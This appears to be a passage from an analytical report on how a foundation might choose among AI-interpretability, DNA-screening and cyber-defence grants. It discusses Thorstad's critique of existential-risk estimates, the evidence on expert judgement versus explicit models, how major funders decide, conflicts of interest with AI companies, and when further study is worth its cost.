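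Funders can reduce some of these risks by paying for repairs and technicians rather than for the publication of attack tools, or by giving only verified defenders access to those tools. For alignment research, Kapelko suggests favouring work whose results do not improve simply because models become more capable in general. This criterion would exclude some useful research, but funders could measure whether a project meets it.

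When it is still unclear whether a project will do good or harm, the funder should include the possible harm in the expected benefit. A project with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm has an expected benefit of 0.2 units, a fifth of what an analyst would get by assuming success. Refusing every project that might do harm would rule out most research, including much that is worthwhile in expectation.

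### How later risks reduce the value of survival

Thorstad's main criticism concerns estimates that count future generations. Preventing extinction this century doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive for a million years, because something else could destroy it in the next century or the one after.

Let *r* be the total risk of extinction in each century and *v* the value of a century of human life. A programme that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk prevents extinction with probability *f* × *r*. If the risk stays at *r* in every later century, the future that the programme saves is worth *v*/*r* on average. Multiplying the two gives

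*(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v*

Removing a tenth of this century's extinction risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes extinction more likely but also shortens the future that a programme would save, and the two effects cancel.

A biosecurity programme reduces only the biological part of the risk, *b*, so its value is *f* × *v* × *b*/*r*. Thorstad applied this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme, which removes 1% of the biological risk. With 10 billion people alive, a century contains 10¹² life-years. If *b* is 2% and *r* is 20%, the programme adds a billion life-years at $250 each, compared with 12.5 cents in the original estimate. The same calculation gives these costs per life-year:

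| Basis of the biological risk | Original estimate | Total risk of 20% a century | Total risk of 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| Risky laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Past wars and terrorism | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad prints $13 instead of $25 for the survey-based estimate at a total risk of 1%, but $13 would require the biological risk to be larger than the total. Only the survey-based estimate with a low total risk is below Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities.

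The usual reply is that the danger may be concentrated in a short period. If humanity learns to control AI and engineered diseases, the risk could fall to a very low level and stay there. *High risk, low reward*, another paper by Thorstad, shows how much this assumption changes the estimate. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life, 160 times as much as without the assumption. The value falls to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

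With the two-century version, the survey-based biosecurity estimate drops to between $2 and $6 per life-year. The other two estimates remain above $200 per life-year, so the reply is enough to defend the estimate only for someone who already thinks the biological risk is fairly high.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far. New technology is the main source of today's danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but each country has an incentive to let others pay. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a device for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct one towards it. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the dangerous period, which many people who work on AI risk consider the most likely way for it to end.

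Someone who shares these doubts might still give the reply some probability. The forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* supposes a 10% chance that a nearly risk-free state is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity before it gets there. These assumptions reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of only 100. But even that discount raises two of the three original biosecurity estimates to $1,800 or more per life-year. The post still concludes that reducing existential risk easily takes priority, because it allows for a future with 10⁵² people, far more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

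Thorstad also questions such large populations. One projection cited in *Three mistakes* gives only 20 to 30 billion future people if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. Counting them would multiply interpretability's estimated benefit by less than ten, whereas using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure would multiply it by about 30,000. Our main comparison counts only people alive today, so it avoids nearly all of this dispute.

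### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

If a funder accepts that 10⁵² people might live in the future, even a one in 10³⁰ chance of securing that future is worth 10²² expected lives, far more than the 400,000 deaths averted by the interpretability grant in the worked comparison. A security patch for a hospital might have such a chance, through some unlikely chain of events. The ranking of our three proposals would then depend on which had the largest of these tiny probabilities, and no experiment or survey could measure them.

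*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why this is hard to avoid. Someone with one certain year left to live is offered a 99.9% chance of ten years instead, but will die that night if the gamble fails. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die that night.

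Any theory for choosing between such gambles has one of three awkward implications. Under a reckless theory, it is right to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes right to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a minute increase in risk. Under the third kind of theory, every trade in such a series is an improvement, but the last gamble is not better than the first.

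One way to avoid recklessness is to put an upper limit on how much value an outcome can have. Each extra person would then add less value as the total approached the limit. Beckstead and Thomas object that how much a person adds could depend on what happened in distant places and times that nobody can affect. Another way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But any threshold is arbitrary, and a thousand projects that each fall below it could together make a real difference.

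Another reply is that larger claims deserve smaller probabilities, and shrinkage has this effect. With the earlier prior, an estimate of 10³⁰ times the typical project, uncertain by ten orders of magnitude, shrinks to a median of 1.2 times. This works only because the prior makes extreme values almost impossible. If someone gives even a one-in-a-trillion chance to a prior that allows extreme values, those values dominate the average again, which is *Contra Thorstad*'s objection to such solutions.

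The case for work on AI risk does not have to depend on probabilities like these. The interpretability grant has an estimated one in 20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people routinely pay for protection against dangers about that unlikely. The estimate may be far too high, but a funder can dispute its inputs without deciding how to value a future of 10⁵² people.

### Cluelessness about the long run

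Even ordinary actions have effects that nobody can foresee. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children are born. What those children do will matter far more than the help did. The good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out, because the typical size of a sum of random effects grows with their number.

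In *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues that this simple kind of ignorance need not affect decisions. Helping might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and there is no reason to think either more likely. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel in expectation, though not in fact. This reasoning gives possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. The philosopher James Lenman rejects that principle, which can produce contradictions. A book of unknown colour has a one in two chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but one in ten if the options are ten colours.

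Greaves thinks a more complex kind of cluelessness is a real problem, because the reasons on each side are different and do not balance neatly. A screening law might establish international habits of oversight that prevent later disasters, or it might push research towards countries with weaker rules. It is not obvious how much weight each possibility deserves. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

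Small differences in judgement can then determine whether a grant looks beneficial or harmful. Suppose the long-run effect of a grant is 1,000 times as large as its foreseeable benefit, and could be good or bad. If the chance that it is good is 50.1%, the long-run effect adds twice the foreseeable benefit in expectation. If the chance is 49.9%, it subtracts the same amount, which makes the grant harmful in expectation. A funder couldn't work out which figure is right from better data on detection rates or the cost of patches.

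Some people answer that reducing existential risk avoids the problem, because human survival is a foreseeable effect that matters more than the others. Thorstad replies that leading estimates overlooked three important factors, so they may well have overlooked others. Knowing that survival is good also isn't enough if the funder can't tell whether a grant makes it more likely, as when interpretability research speeds up AI.

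Another answer is that a funder has to act on some best guess, because holding on to the money also has unforeseeable effects. Cluelessness is therefore not a reason to do nothing, or to favour cyber-defence merely because its first effects are easier to see. But a funder who ranks the proposals by their foreseeable benefits is assuming, with little evidence, that the long-run effects do not favour one over another.

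## Explicit models or judgement: the arguments and the evidence

Our foundation can rely on an explicit model, a written calculation whose inputs and rule others can inspect and change, or on judgement, an overall assessment not determined by a written rule. Because so many errors can enter an estimate, a funder might reasonably ask experienced staff which proposals look best instead of calculating, though staff also make mistakes, and theirs are harder to see. Most funders use both methods, so they mainly disagree about which should prevail when the two conflict.

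### The case for explicit models

The argument for models has three premises:

- Every division of a budget implies trade-offs, whether or not the funder has stated them.
- Other people can check and correct a trade-off only if somebody has written it down.
- Fixed rules usually predict outcomes at least as well as experts who combine the information in their heads.

A funder might pay for a project that averts one death for every $2 million and turn down another that would avert one for every $50,000. Moving $2 million from the first to the second would avert 39 more deaths. A funder that never works out these prices could repeat this mistake for years. The usual objection is that the two prices may not be equally trustworthy. If the first comes from accident records and the second from a chain of guesses, the funder may be right to turn down the cheaper project. It could still write down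 how heavily it discounts the guesses, so that others could dispute the discount.

Publishing a model lets critics correct it. Because Millett and Snyder-Beattie published their formula, Thorstad could show that it ignored later extinction risks. If a grantmaker had simply felt that biosecurity was promising, Thorstad would have had no reasoning to correct. But mistakes in published models can still spread, as when the European Commission copied RAND's misapplied epidemic forecast into its own appraisal. Officials may be more willing to copy a number from a model than an opinion from an expert.

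The third premise has the most evidence behind it. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those of fixed rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%. This pattern held regardless of the experts' experience, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the people concerned. The interview result should worry grantmakers who rely heavily on conversations with applicants.

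But researchers can build such rules because they know how earlier cases turned out. A hospital with records of 10,000 former patients can work out which symptoms predicted a relapse, and how strongly. No funder has comparable records of which grants prevented a catastrophe, so nobody could estimate the factors in our worked comparison's interpretability chain this way. They were one analyst's guesses. Combining them by a fixed rule may avoid some errors of arithmetic and consistency, but the result still depends on judgement.

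The findings of Grove and colleagues are more relevant to outcomes that funders can observe within a year or two, such as whether a new group hires the researchers it promised to hire, or whether a DNA supplier starts screening its orders. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, which might be enough to fit a simple rule that predicts such outcomes and test it on later grants. The rule would help funders choose between two interpretability groups, but it would be much less useful for choosing between interpretability and DNA screening.

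### The case for judgement

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case against relying on rough calculations. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, but a diner who looked only at the estimates would choose the first restaurant. A beer-rating site avoids this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. The same adjustment would lower the first restaurant's rating to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70.

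This is the same kind of correction as the one for the optimiser's curse. Karnofsky also claims that donors can rarely use a formula to make it. The beer site can calculate its average score, but nobody knows how much good the average charity does per dollar. It is also unclear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. Even the beer site had no formal justification for choosing ten imaginary reviews, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it used fewer. GiveWell therefore preferred strong evidence of a large benefit to weak evidence of a far larger one, and admitted to using "a strong dose of intuition".

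Karnofsky also worried that if donors rewarded only the highest estimate, charities would do best to announce ambitious aims and reveal little about their results. Donors would also have no reason to pay for a sceptical investigation of the leading option. His point about charities is persuasive, but his point about donors applies only to careless users of models, because a model can estimate the value of an investigation that might change a large decision.

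Grantmakers who rely on intuition are also using a prior. If an analyst can't justify giving a prior the weight of ten imaginary reviews rather than a hundred, a grantmaker can't justify the strength of an intuitive prior either, and outsiders can't see how much it changed the estimate. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than his formal argument, and expected to keep objecting to taking estimates literally even if that argument proved wrong, so critics have little to test.

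GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), also by Karnofsky, contrasts two ways of using the same information. Sequence thinking means following one chain of reasoning and accepting whatever conclusion the best guesses imply. Cluster thinking means assessing the decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of any that are very uncertain. Under cluster thinking, an unreliable argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than an unreliable argument that it is ten times as good.

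In GiveWell's example, one charity vaccinates children and the other does research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker cuts the vaccination charity's estimate by 50% twice, and cuts the space charity's by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% for various doubts. These cuts reduce the space charity's estimate by a factor 2,000 times larger, but the sequence thinker still chooses it if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher. A cluster thinker counts the higher final estimate as one point in the space charity's favour, but chooses the vaccination charity. It also has a good estimate, along with a better organisation, more support from experts and a stronger record among similar charities.

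One reason to think this way is that a single badly wrong probability can ruin an estimate that multiplies many together. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that must all hold for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to work, and gave each a probability of 50–80%. At 65% each, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If the true probability of one condition is 1 in 100,000, that result is 65,000 times too high. Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models. When one model disagrees with the others by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation is a programming error.

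For our three proposals, the explicit estimate favours interpretability by a factor of 150. The evidence from controlled experiments looks better for cyber-defence, and donors have spent little on screening, which suggests that more money could do a lot there. A cluster thinker might choose screening, because interpretability leads only on the explicit estimate, which is the least reliable perspective. But interpretability would look better again if someone added two more perspectives: many AI researchers worry about losing control, and the largest funder is expanding its AI safety work. Those two may not be independent, since funders and researchers talk to each other, and cluster thinking has no rule for deciding what counts as a separate perspective.

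Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments can also lead a cluster thinker to persistently underfund an option that really is 1,000 times better. Cluster thinkers also want stronger support for unusual conclusions, and in 2014 spending heavily on AI risk was one. Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism. His GiveWell article describes sequence thinking as better for generating ideas and for open discussion, and as probably scarcer in the world than cluster thinking.

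Zabel responded to Trazzi's call for public estimates by warning that they would soon go out of date. Experience also goes out of date. A grantmaker who learned in 2023 which interpretability methods were promising may be wrong about today's models. An analyst can update a spreadsheet in an afternoon when only an input has changed, but may have to rebuild it when people's understanding of the problem changes. An attentive grantmaker can adjust to both kinds of change without having to rebuild a spreadsheet, which gives judgement an advantage in a field that moves this quickly.

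### How well reviewers predict results

Science agencies have relied on expert judgement for decades, and they have better records than AI funders do. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that reviewers had scored more highly produced better results, even after controlling for the applicant's past publications, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations.

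Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in that data that scored in the top 20%. They also found a correlation, but the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The two findings are compatible. Some grants produce hundreds of times as many citations as others, so an average difference of 15% hardly helps a funder predict how a particular grant will turn out.

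Both studies cover only funded applications, so they can't show how well reviewers separate good applications from bad ones. Reviewers may be better at that than at comparing funded applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap would arise by chance, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones.

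*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites measures of agreement between reviewers, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical scores. They range from 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and from 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging scores from more reviewers improves reliability. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three independent scores has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of ten has 0.81.

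Choosing different reviewers may help less. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and tested whether agreement depended on factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Most of the effects were small. Some disagreement is also useful because reviewers bring different knowledge to an application (*Registered report protocol*).

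Agreement can be much higher. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers of a large EU grant programme, where usually three experts assess each proposal separately and then discuss it. The high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. Reviewers can agree and all be wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that they predict results well.

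*Research Funding* cites the weak predictions at the NIH to argue for a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the poor applications and a random draw selects from the rest. A lottery could save our foundation time on dozens of similar small grants. It makes much less sense for choosing between interpretability, screening and cyber-defence, where the expected benefits may differ by orders of magnitude.

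These studies measure success mainly by publications and citations, but a much-cited paper on AI deception might not reduce the risk. AI grantmakers often know applicants personally, which could make their judgement better informed or more biased than an NIH panel's. None of the studies compared reviewers with a cost-effectiveness model, so the reviewers' poor record doesn't show that a model would have done better.

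### How the main funders decide

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, relies mostly on the judgement of the two people who approve a typical grant. In one case, they approved a grant within two weeks of the first conversation. If each person's assessment has a reliability of 0.3, the average of two independent assessments has a reliability of 0.46. The actual reliability may be lower, because the second person usually learns about the project from the first. Coefficient Giving has accepted that risk to move faster, which is sensible if a late grant does much less good.

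Quick decisions can still depend on earlier analysis. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", in which staff design a missing project and then look for someone to run it. This requires a model of which problems matter most, although the model may contain no numbers.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a more formal procedure. Oliver Habryka, who helped build it, explained it in a conversation with Austin Chen. Several recommenders read the applications, and each specifies which organisation should receive the first $10,000, the next $10,000 and so on, based on the marginal value they see in each organisation. The donor then decides how much money to assign to each recommender, and software simulates the resulting grants.

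Suppose two recommenders control $500,000 each and both want to fund organisation X first, up to a combined $400,000. The first recommender's next choice is Y, and the second's is Z. If they share the cost of X equally, X receives $400,000 and Y and Z receive $300,000 each. The donor can see that a further $200,000 would be split between Y and Z, and can decide whether that is worthwhile before committing the money.

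A recommender can try to exploit this procedure. If the second recommender leaves X out, expecting the first to pay for it, Z receives $500,000 and Y only $100,000. Habryka therefore thinks it important that the donor moves last and can take money away from a recommender who seems to be doing this. SFF's procedure uses a formula to combine judgements that are as subjective as anyone else's.

Habryka also criticises how SFF runs the process. Applicants have to give the same answers in several places, every recommender is expected to read every application, and the main round happens only once a year. SFF also stopped making its faster "speculation grants" to advocacy groups, and Habryka's rough guess is that this delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding. Habryka is planning a rival platform, but Chen, who had applied to SFF, also found the application unusually complicated.

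Manifund gives "regrantors" personal budgets, which they can grant on their own judgement. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few opportunities that others have missed. This is plausible for small grants, but less likely to hold for a regrantor's tenth grant or for a $100 million decision that no single person knows enough to make.

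Manifund supports its case with a list of successes, including a $7,200 grant that funded five weeks of the philosopher Rob Long's work on AI consciousness. Long later founded an organisation that has raised more than $2 million. Because Manifund chose the examples after seeing how they turned out, readers can't tell from the list how often its regrantors succeed. Manifund does publish all its past grants, so an outsider could check the failures too.

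Any such check would need many grants. *Our grantmaking process* describes "hits-based giving", in which a fund accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, as a venture capital firm does. If an average grantmaker has a 1 in 20 chance of a large success on each grant, and a better one has a 1 in 10 chance, then after 20 grants each, the average grantmaker has a 26% chance of at least two large successes and the better one has a 12% chance of none. A funder who promoted people based on 20 grants would often promote the wrong person.

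### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is $15,000 to $50,000 an hour, so spending a week building a model may delay $600,000 to $2 million in other grants. Coefficient Giving says that when it makes one fewer hire, the money that person would have directed usually stays in an account for another year.

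These figures come from a job advertisement, and a reader who had served as a temporary SFF recommender disputed them. SFF hires these recommenders for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. The reader also named five organisations that could each use another $10 million.

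A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may be looking for other donors, its next dollar may do less good than Coefficient Giving requires, or its application may still be waiting for review. The new staff would also spend most of their time on strategy and on creating organisations, which takes far longer than assessing applications. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had earlier agreed that a lack of grantmakers was limiting its spending, but was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. The main shortage therefore seems to be of people who can create good projects. Temporary recommenders could probably handle many of the simpler grants.

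### Ties to AI companies

Relying on judgement is riskier when decision-makers share interests with the companies they are trying to make safer. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, worked out the mathematics of the correction in GiveWell's 2011 article. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

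Much more money may come from Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic was worth more than four times that after its first day of trading. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so journalists who report on these conflicts of interest may have one too.

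*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* explains how ties to AI companies could distort decisions without anyone intending it. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, made AI safety a priority. Some of its members joined AI companies and became rich, and their donations now go to organisations that evaluate those companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies to lead the opposition to them.

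Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) adds that much of the money pays for conferences, fellowships and think tanks run by people within the movement. By its count, about $490 million of Coefficient Giving's $840 million in grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. Jacobin also argues that a field containing Anthropic, a company worth $1.5 trillion, can't be neglected. This argument is weak because Anthropic's investors are mostly paying to develop and sell AI, and very little of their money goes to outside groups that check its safety.

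These criticisms establish that the ties exist, but not that they changed particular grants. Establishing that would require comparing similar proposals that differed in how much they threatened AI companies. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving might instead have declined because it expected the campaign to fail, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing its reasoning.

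For our foundation, the conflict of interest barely affects the choice between screening and cyber-defence. It matters more for interpretability, which can improve a company's products and reputation, and it matters most when the alternative is a campaign to slow AI development. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", which may be good advice but would also profit people with Anthropic shares.

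An explicit model would let outsiders see whether a funder had given such a campaign an implausibly low chance of success, but a biased funder could still choose the inputs. Rules about who may donate or make decisions protect against bias more directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and several other safety groups have published no policy on donations from the companies' staff.

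### Positions between the two

A funder can use a model to inform a decision without following its result automatically. One simple way is to use a scoring sheet. Staff agree beforehand how many points each quality is worth, score every proposal, and write down their reasons whenever they overrule the total. They can then use these notes to compare the grants they approved despite low scores with the other grants. A funder who overrules the model only when the result is unwelcome gains little from using it.

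Another option, suggested by Nanda, is to make estimates conditional on a worldview, meaning a set of basic assumptions about what matters and what is likely to happen. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* takes a similar approach qualitatively. It assumes that a ruthless, unaligned superintelligence is the likely default and would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, so it supports only projects that might delay or prevent one. Donors who reject that assumption can see that the priorities may not apply to them, but donors who are unsure still have to decide how much money to allocate under each worldview.

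Some funders would divide the budget among worldviews in proportion to how likely they think each is to be right. This can appear to sacrifice much of the expected benefit. Suppose the foundation gives a 10% chance to a view on which each dollar for interpretability does 150 units of good, and a 90% chance to a view on which it does none. Screening does one unit of good per dollar on both views. Interpretability has an expected benefit of 15 units per dollar, so a funder who maximises expected benefit would give it the whole $100 million and expect 1.5 billion units. A funder who gives 10% to interpretability and 90% to screening would expect only 240 million.

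Diminishing returns would reduce that loss. A funder might also accept the loss because the figure of 150 is doubtful, or because the two views use different units. For instance, one may count only extinction, while the other counts deaths among people alive today. Without an exchange rate between them, the funder can't calculate a single expected total to maximise.

The division of the budget depends on how the funder defines the worldviews. If two worldviews get equal shares and the funder then splits one of them, "AI is dangerous", into "dangerous soon" and "dangerous later", AI's share rises from a half to two-thirds. Weighting each worldview by its probability avoids this, but somebody still has to judge the probabilities. The funder can also trade shares between worldviews across years. On a worldview in which AI transforms the world by 2029, money in 2032 is useless, so the funder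 could give that worldview more of the budget now in exchange for its later share. The expected result would be better by both worldviews' standards than a fixed split every year.

Coefficient Giving divides its AI work in a similar way. Most of its AI teams cover a theme and spread their work across different assumptions about when transformative AI will arrive, while a separate team plans for the possibility that it arrives within a few years. In 2014 GiveWell likewise expected to recommend projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk without first settling which mattered most.

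A more cautious funder could look for options that do tolerably well under many assumptions. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios, a different one of our three proposals is the only one that matters in each, and quadrupling the money for a proposal doubles its benefit. If the foundation gives everything to one proposal, it gets the full benefit in one scenario and nothing in the other two. If it gives each a third, it gets 58% of the full benefit in every scenario. If returns do not diminish, the even split gets 33% in each, so it has the same average as a single large grant but no chance of complete failure.

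This method treats 58% of a small benefit as equal to 58% of an enormous one, and it gives weight to any scenario someone lists. It works better for finding individual projects that are useful in many scenarios. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would reduce infections whether a pandemic began naturally, through a laboratory accident or through an AI-assisted attack.

### When a study is worth its cost

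For our foundation, a $200,000 study of how to spend $100 million pays for itself if it makes the money do about 0.2% more good. If the same study were paid for out of a $500,000 grant, the remaining $300,000 would have to do two-thirds more good per dollar. Small donors should therefore mostly use other people's estimates or trust a grantmaker, while a large foundation can afford a good deal of analysis.

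A study has this kind of value only if it might change the decision. Suppose interpretability has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good per dollar and an 80% chance of doing none, an average of 2, while screening reliably does 1.5. Without more information, the foundation should choose interpretability. Suppose it first commissions a study that gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether or not interpretability works. A favourable result raises interpretability's expected benefit to 3.7 units per dollar. An unfavourable result lowers it to 0.97, and the foundation should switch to screening. The study therefore raises the average benefit from 2 to 2.33 units per dollar. This improvement of about 16% is 80 times what the study has to achieve.

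If screening did only 0.5 units of good per dollar, the same study would be worthless for this decision, because interpretability would still be better even after an unfavourable result. An analyst should therefore begin with a rough model and look for inputs that could plausibly reverse the ranking. In our worked comparison, the average death toll of an AI catastrophe matters much more than the price of a software patch, but we may not learn much about it from a study. The best inputs to study are both important to the ranking and possible to learn about.

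Waiting for the study can lose more value than the study costs. If grants do 20% less good for every year they arrive late, holding back the whole $100 million for three months loses about 5% of the benefit, equivalent to $5 million. To break even, the study would then have to improve the decision by about 5.2% instead of 0.2%. The foundation can avoid most of this loss by paying each promising applicant enough to start work and delaying only later payments until it has the study's results.
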